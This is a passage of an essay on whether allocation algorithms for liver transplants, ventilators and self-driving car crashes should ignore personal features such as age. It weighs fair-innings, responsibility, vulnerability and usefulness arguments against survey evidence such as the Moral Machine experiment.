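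*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) proposes that the public say what an allocation policy should achieve and that algorithms work out the weights, because people who choose between two patients can't foresee the long-term effects of a whole policy. That is a fair criticism of surveys that ask people to pick a patient. But anyone who followed this advice would have seen the five-year limit as a technical detail, yet it changed which age group received livers. The public would also have to see a policy's expected results for different groups before approving it.

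### Is choosing a goal better than ranking people?

Giving the ventilator to Y because she would gain more from it is morally different from giving it to her because she is a judge, even though Z dies either way. A hospital that goes by the largest gain makes no claim that Y's life is worth more than Z's, and it would give Z the ventilator if their medical conditions were exchanged. A hospital that chose Y because she was a judge would be telling Z that he counts for less, and he could satisfy its rule only by becoming a different person.

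A goal that always disadvantages people with a permanent muscle disease affects them much as a ranking of people would. One way to test the designers' motives is to ask whether they would keep the rule if it burdened a different group. Developers who chose a five-year limit because they lacked data would presumably have chosen it even if it had disadvantaged the old. That clears them of prejudice, but they should still correct the limit once they know its effects.

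### What auditors can find

A written formula lets outsiders check a decision in a way that a surgeon's intuition doesn't. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team built a web page that calculates the liver score, and Meredith used it to discover how much her age counted against her. Harrison also helped report the cancer error, which shows up only when somebody runs simulated patients through the score. Neither discovery would have been possible if each transplant centre had used its own judgment.

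But an audit can only check a score against some standard, so the choice of standard matters. The liver scheme began well by its own main standard. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, and that patients lived longer after joining the list. The later figures are less impressive. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Neither result would show that younger patients were waiting longer, because someone first had to decide that the difference between age groups was worth measuring.

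Faults also take much longer to repair than to find. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement, seven patient organisations were still asking for a clear explanation of the weights ten years after the first warning about the five-year limit. PSC is a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. The British Liver Trust helped gather the views of patients and families for an official review of the scheme.

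That review recommended large changes. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from September 2025, the review proposed a simpler score based on need that would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to calculate their own scores and appeal. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025), the medical director for transplantation announced that the committee had finished and that implementation would follow. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's website still described the old benefit score as its method for matching livers. Younger patients therefore had to wait for a new system even after the official review had accepted much of their case. PSC Support complained that some changes agreed earlier had not taken effect after more than five years.

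### Can people with different values accept the same rule?

People can accept the same rule without sharing a theory of fairness. In the ventilator example, somebody who wants the most survivors would choose Y. So would a self-interested person who is equally likely to be any of the three patients, since her chance of survival is 42% if Y gets the ventilator, 40% if Z does and 35% if X does. Somebody who gives priority to the patient in greatest danger would prefer Z, but would probably find Y much easier to accept than X. They can all at least agree to reject the rule that favours X.

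For livers, there is little agreement beyond this. Many countries rank patients mainly by urgency, using a score that predicts death on the waiting list. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey in Germany, notes that the most urgent patients often do worse after a transplant, but also that definitions of benefit compete. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* presents a benefit score and acknowledges that there is still no consensus on whether benefit should count at all.

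Quality of life is even more divisive, partly because the phrase covers two proposals, and a person could consistently support the first and reject the second. The patient organisations want a liver score to include how badly someone is suffering on the waiting list, which would raise the priority of a young woman whose constant itching keeps her awake. Quality-adjusted life years instead count how well someone would live after treatment, which critics oppose because it lowers the priority of disabled people.

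People with different values can sometimes accept the same rule, but this depends on the rule and the people, so a designer has to establish it case by case. Where people disagree, the losing side needs another reason to comply, such as a fair vote or a real chance to have the rule changed.

### Person-blind but not value-free

A defender of physical measures can admit that a machine's goal reflects somebody's values and still hold that the machine should ignore who people are. The critic's best reply is that this position is inconsistent, because people reasonably disagree about goals, just as they do about how to rank people.

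The defender can answer that a hospital with one ventilator and three patients needs a decision rule, though it doesn't need to rank the patients. Drawing lots is a rule, and so is giving the ventilator to whoever arrived first. Leaving it unused would also be a choice, and the worst one. Nobody can reasonably demand neutrality between values from a hospital that can't provide it.

This answer explains why the hospital may adopt a disputed goal. But if a fair public procedure can settle whether to favour gain or urgency, the critic will ask why it couldn't also settle whether to favour the young. Refusing to rank people therefore needs a justification other than disagreement, such as the principle of equal dignity, which the German commission relied on. That principle makes the position consistent, but people who reject the principle have no reason to accept the position.

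Designers also face practical pressure to bring personal characteristics back in, and its strength depends on the goal. START mostly measures how much danger an adult is in now, and it loses little accuracy by ignoring old age. Short-term survival is harder to predict without age, as the intensive-care data showed. Lifetime gain is almost impossible to predict without it, because the number of years a person has left depends so heavily on age. A designer who insists on a person-blind rule therefore has to give up the goal of saving the most years of life, or pursue it very inaccurately.

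## Whether any personal difference should count

Hardly anyone defends sparing people because of their sex or wealth. Four other reasons for treating people differently are harder to dismiss: the young have lived less of their lives, some people caused the danger, some cannot protect themselves, and some can save others if they survive. Anyone who holds premise 2, that a machine should not rank people by who they are, needs an answer to each.

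### Age

One reason to favour the young is efficiency, since saving a 20-year-old usually adds more years of life than saving a 70-year-old. *Healthcare Priorities*, a philosophy paper on age and medicine, distinguishes this reason from other justifications. *COVID-19*, a polemic against lockdowns, quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if life is good, more of it is better. Other things being equal, curing a disease that kills children therefore does more good than curing one that kills people in their eighties.

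The other main reason is fairness, which the economist Alan Williams called the "fair innings" argument, after a batsman's turn in cricket. According to *One and done?*, he thought death is always a misfortune for someone who wants to go on living, but a tragedy only if it comes early. Williams included himself among the elderly people he thought should accept a lower priority.

The two arguments can favour different people. Suppose a woman of 25 has a lung disease and would live another 10 years if a car spared her, while a healthy man of 60 would live another 25. Counting the years each has left favours the man, but fair innings favours the woman, because she would die at 25 and he has already lived to 60. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues that the underlying concern is the age at which people will die without help, and it quotes Kappel and Sandøe's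 remark that extending old lives instead of young ones is "like giving money to the rich instead of the poor". Young disabled people therefore fare much better under fair innings than under a count of life-years.

Critics reply that a man of 70 loses everything he has left, just as a woman of 20 does. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, reports that Spain's health ministry rejected fair innings as a violation of equal human dignity, and a Belgian advisory committee also rejected it. Only a few guidelines adopted it. Australian and New Zealand intensive-care doctors used it to choose between patients with similar clinical priority, and Pakistan's bioethics committee set out five age ranges to compare.

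Defenders have a good answer to the charge of discrimination, because everyone who is old was once young. Suppose a car must hit either someone of 20, who would otherwise live 60 more years, or someone of 70, who would live 15. A person equally likely to be either would lose 7.5 years on average if cars always spare the younger, 18.75 if they toss a coin, and 30 if they always spare the older. The lone cyclist's case is different from age because she may belong to the smaller group all her life. No similar argument could justify ranking people by sex or race.

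The answer is weaker for people who are 70 today. Self-driving cars did not exist when they were young, so the rule would disadvantage them now without having protected them earlier. The answer also does not satisfy someone who thinks that a person's claim to be saved is equally strong at every age.

### Responsibility for the danger

Suppose three people run across the road against a red light. The car can't stop, and it can miss them only by swerving onto the pavement and hitting a woman who is waiting to cross. A rule that saves the most lives would make the car hit her. Many people would object that the three took the risk, while she obeyed the law.

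The usual objection is that death is far too harsh a penalty for jaywalking. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the argument, because someone can think the three jaywalkers don't deserve to die and still think the danger they created should not fall on a bystander.

In practice, a car can't determine why somebody is in the road. Penalising people for crossing away from a designated crossing may also penalise them for the design of their streets, because someone whose nearest crossing is a kilometre away has more reason to cross without one.

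### Special protection for the vulnerable

One argument for protecting children is that they can't judge traffic as well as adults can and had no part in designing the roads. This differs from the fair innings argument. A man of 85 with dementia has had a long life, but he is as unable to protect himself from a car as a small child is.

Giving priority to vulnerable people can favour the old. For *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (2021), Kuylen, Kim and colleagues held four online workshops with 22 people from south-east London. The researchers presented four principles for allocating intensive care, none based on vulnerability, but participants kept raising it. Some meant groups that the virus hit hardest, such as the elderly, and others meant whichever patient was sickest. Participants disagreed about whether extra help for vulnerable groups would itself be discrimination.

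The main objection is that this principle, taken to its limit, means treating the people least likely to benefit. Participants who favoured it accepted that doctors should stop where treatment would be almost useless, but deciding where that is again requires a threshold. In traffic, the principle is easiest to defend before a crash becomes unavoidable. A car that slows down early near a school protects children without hitting anyone else instead.

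### Usefulness to others

Suppose a hospital is short of nurses and ventilators, and two patients each have a 60% chance of surviving with the last ventilator and no chance without it. One is a nurse who, if she recovers, will return to work and save an average of 0.5 patients who would otherwise die. Treating her leads to 0.9 expected survivors, compared with 0.6 for treating the other patient. The extra 0.3 comes from the patients she would save, and her own life counts the same as the other patient's.

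Giving a nurse priority for a ventilator so that she can go back to treating patients works only if she returns before the shortage ends. Someone ill enough to need a ventilator may take weeks to recover, so many nurses could come back too late. Priority would then be a reward for service, which needs a different defence.

Usefulness is also hard to limit to emergencies. A mother of three is useful to her children, and Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people who gave kidneys to patients with dependents may have been thinking of the effects on families. If so, patients without children lost priority because fewer people relied on them. Medical staff, who help write rationing plans, also have a personal stake in whether usefulness counts. The argument for counting it is very weak in traffic, because a car can't identify nurses, and outside an emergency a colleague can usually take over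 their patients.

### Why a blind rule rejects all four at once

A person-blind rule withholds the facts that these reasons depend on, whether or not the reasons are good. For example, a program that never receives a person's age can't apply either a good argument about age or a prejudice about it.

Responsibility is a borderline case, because the Munich planner takes it into account but is still person-blind. A rule that rejects all four reasons must be impartial in the strict sense Paulo and colleagues use and ignore every difference between individuals.

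The appeal of excluding all personal differences is clearest when they give conflicting reasons about whom to spare. For example, a car might have to hit either a 35-year-old doctor who ran across against the light or a 75-year-old wheelchair user who was crossing legally.

| Reason | Person it favours |
|---|---|
| Fair innings | The doctor |
| Usefulness to others | The doctor |
| Responsibility for the danger | The wheelchair user |
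| Special protection for the vulnerable | The wheelchair user |

Reasonable people who accept all four reasons will still disagree about how much each should count. A blind rule avoids that dispute, but it excludes sound reasons along with bad ones. That loss is acceptable if officials would otherwise abuse the exceptions or apply them inconsistently. It is harder to justify ruling out a single narrow exception that an inspector can check.

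### Forty million forced choices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw crashes in which a car had to kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The crashes differed in nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed the chance that visitors would spare a group.

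Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, roughly 75% compared with 25%. Users spared babies, little girls, little boys and pregnant women most often. They also favoured higher-status people, for example executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

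Self-interest does not seem to explain the preference for the young. Among the 492,921 users who gave details about themselves, both older and younger people favoured the young, though not necessarily to the same degree. The preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group that included Latin America and France.

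Other results give less reason to trust the majority, because they show that people's answers partly reflect the societies they live in, including the injustices. Users in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, presumably because they were used to seeing rules broken.

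Awad and colleagues did not want governments simply to adopt the results, because the participants had chosen to take part and might not represent their countries. But they warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

### Letting people choose equality

Visitors to the Moral Machine had no way to say that sex should not matter, and could only try to ignore it as they judged each crash. Bigman and Gray therefore added an option to treat both groups equally, and nearly everyone chose it when the groups were men and women.

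A second study used a less vague version of the option, which was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Of 843 Americans, 92.6% chose this option for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. For age, 61.1% chose it, down from 77.3% with the earlier wording, according to Paulo and colleagues. The exception was obeying the law, as 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

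In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by structural features, such as the number of people, while the other also used personal features (age, gender and status). The first car was chosen by 89.9% of people. This supports ignoring age less strongly than it seems to, because anyone who wanted to protect children had to choose a car that also favoured the rich.

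Awad and his colleagues thought the original wording favoured equality, and pointed out that the option could just as well have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study used a milder rewording, which still reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

On the sliders, users still favoured people crossing legally and the young. However, users who had favoured executives in the crashes set the status slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues took this as a sign of a bias that users would probably not want a car to act on.

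### Concrete rules and real money

Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine cases each and offered them concrete decision rules instead of "equal treatment". Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time overall.

| Cases | Share choosing the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |
| Impartial rule was to stay on course | 76% |
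| Impartial rule was to choose at random | 67% |
| Impartial rule was to alternate | 61% |

The sample is small, but the difference between the results for sex and age is far too large to be due to chance. Paulo and colleagues suggest that their more concrete wording explains why support for ignoring age was so much lower than in Bigman and Gray's studies. It is easier to endorse equal treatment of the young and the old than a rule under which the child may be the one who dies.

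People who prefer staying on course to a random draw may not mainly want to give each person an equal chance, since the random draw would do that. Paulo and colleagues suggest that staying on course appeals to people because nobody deliberately decides to kill anyone.

De Freitas and Cikara (2021), whose study Paulo and colleagues discuss, measured moral outrage rather than preferences. Cars that deliberately killed members of one group, such as the old or the young, outraged participants more than cars that killed at random. Participants were outraged even when the car killed members of a group they did not favour. A person can apparently prefer saving the young and still object to a machine that targets the old.

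Most of these studies involve no real consequences, but one tested both hypothetical and real choices. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) had students in Germany earn an average of €8.70 each through a tedious task. Some then had to cancel either one person's pay or two other people's, or let a computer choose at random. When the choice was hypothetical, 35% let the computer choose, and when the money was real, 46% did. With about 50 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. But in both groups, many chose the random option even though an average of 1.5 people would lose their pay instead of one.

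They also asked Americans about a hospital algorithm that could save either a 50-year-old patient with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. About half (51%) chose a random draw, 32% chose the older patient and 17% chose the younger. If both would live to 82 after recovering, choosing the younger patient would add an average of 24 years of life, and choosing the older one about 20. Most of those who picked a patient therefore put the better chance of survival ahead of the extra years. But nine years is a small difference in age, and people might well choose differently between a child and a pensioner.

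### Newer studies

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people at a Dutch university to choose between pairs of crashes, then turned the answers into weights that a car could use. In the severe crashes, other things being equal, the odds of choosing to harm someone over 80 were about six times the odds of choosing to harm someone aged 20 to 49. The ratio was about the same for someone who had run into the road without looking compared with someone on a crossing.

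The participants gave an illegal manoeuvre by the car, such as running a red light, about the same weight as these differences between people. But four in five participants were aged 18 to 24, so they were mostly deciding how much less an old person's life should count than the life of someone near their own age. The resulting model predicted only 64% of choices correctly. A manufacturer that used these weights would apply the views of a few dozen students to everyone on the road.

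Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, review driving simulations in which people again tended to spare the young. They criticise crash dilemmas as unrealistic and tested ordinary traffic instead. Professional ethicists judged short scenes that varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. They tended to reach similar verdicts even when they favoured different moral theories. Premise 1 may therefore matter less in everyday driving than in crashes, although these scenes varied the driver and not the people at risk.

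Most of the 150 Americans surveyed by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, preferred an AI that reasons like a thoughtful, informed person when it allocates medical resources or advises on moral dilemmas. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, more than a quarter thought it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information. Someone who would save a child over an adult may not want a car that ignores age. But a car also endangers people who would have decided differently, and it can't decide as all of them would.

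### Talking it over

Longer discussion produced a very different result on age. Participants in Kuylen and colleagues' workshops had eight hours over three weeks to hear about the principles, apply them to cases and argue. Throughout, they firmly rejected fair innings and a related principle that favours the young and middle-aged so that everyone can complete life projects such as a career. Several pointed out that many people don't start the projects they care about until they retire.

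They wanted to save the most lives rather than the most years of life, because in their view "a life is a life". They found a lottery inappropriate and preferred first come, first served, though some noted that people with money might reach the hospital first. By the end, they wanted to balance efficiency with equality and concern for the vulnerable, and to leave groups of doctors some discretion.

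This conflicts with much of the survey evidence. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that in studies with hypothetical scenarios, people's preferences were closest to fair innings. De Silva, Bailey and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value* that people value health gains for children more highly.

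The workshops involved only 22 people, at a time when COVID-19 was killing mainly the old, and the researchers had made a special effort to recruit people over 60. It may be harder to say that the old should come last when old people are in the discussion. Participants could have been polite, or they could have understood something that people clicking through crash scenarios alone had missed. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because someone can want to protect children and still refuse to rank a person of 40 above one of 70.

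### What the surveys can show about what is right

Surveys can show that people disagree, which is part of what premise 1 requires. The disagreement about age persists across different wordings, countries and methods. People also split almost evenly on law-breakers, though that disagreement is about conduct.

The totals from the Moral Machine survey can't show that the majority is right. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the survey had made people choose between Black and white victims. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, and nobody would think that cars should therefore have one. The same doubt applies to age, because a large majority in favor of sparing the young could reflect a sound view about fairness or ordinary contempt for the old. Choosing between these explanations requires an argument such as fair innings.

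Survey answers may also be unstable. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that studies of kidney allocation have found individual responses diverse and unstable, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) treats such shifts over time as a problem for aligning AI with human feedback. Awad and colleagues expect that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people. Surveys also leave out young children, whom these rules would affect as much as anyone.

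Surveys are still useful for more than predicting a backlash. Slider responses showed a preference that people disown when they see it stated, and participants in the London workshops raised a principle that the researchers had left out. Unlike a percentage alone, both findings give designers something to reason about.

Premise 1 holds for age, but premise 2 does not follow for every use of age. A full ranking by age would be hard to defend, since fair innings, life-years and vulnerability would put a sick woman of 25, a healthy man of 60 and a confused man of 85 in different orders. But the reasons mostly support sparing young children, who have had the least life, usually have the most years ahead, bear the least blame for running into the road and are the least able to protect themselves. People who otherwise disagree might therefore accept a rule that spares the child when the two paths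 are otherwise equal. Such a rule would cause no more deaths than a coin toss.

But this exception would take away the old man's even chance of survival because of his age. German and European law forbids that, and anyone who rejects ranking because people have equal dignity would reject the exception too.
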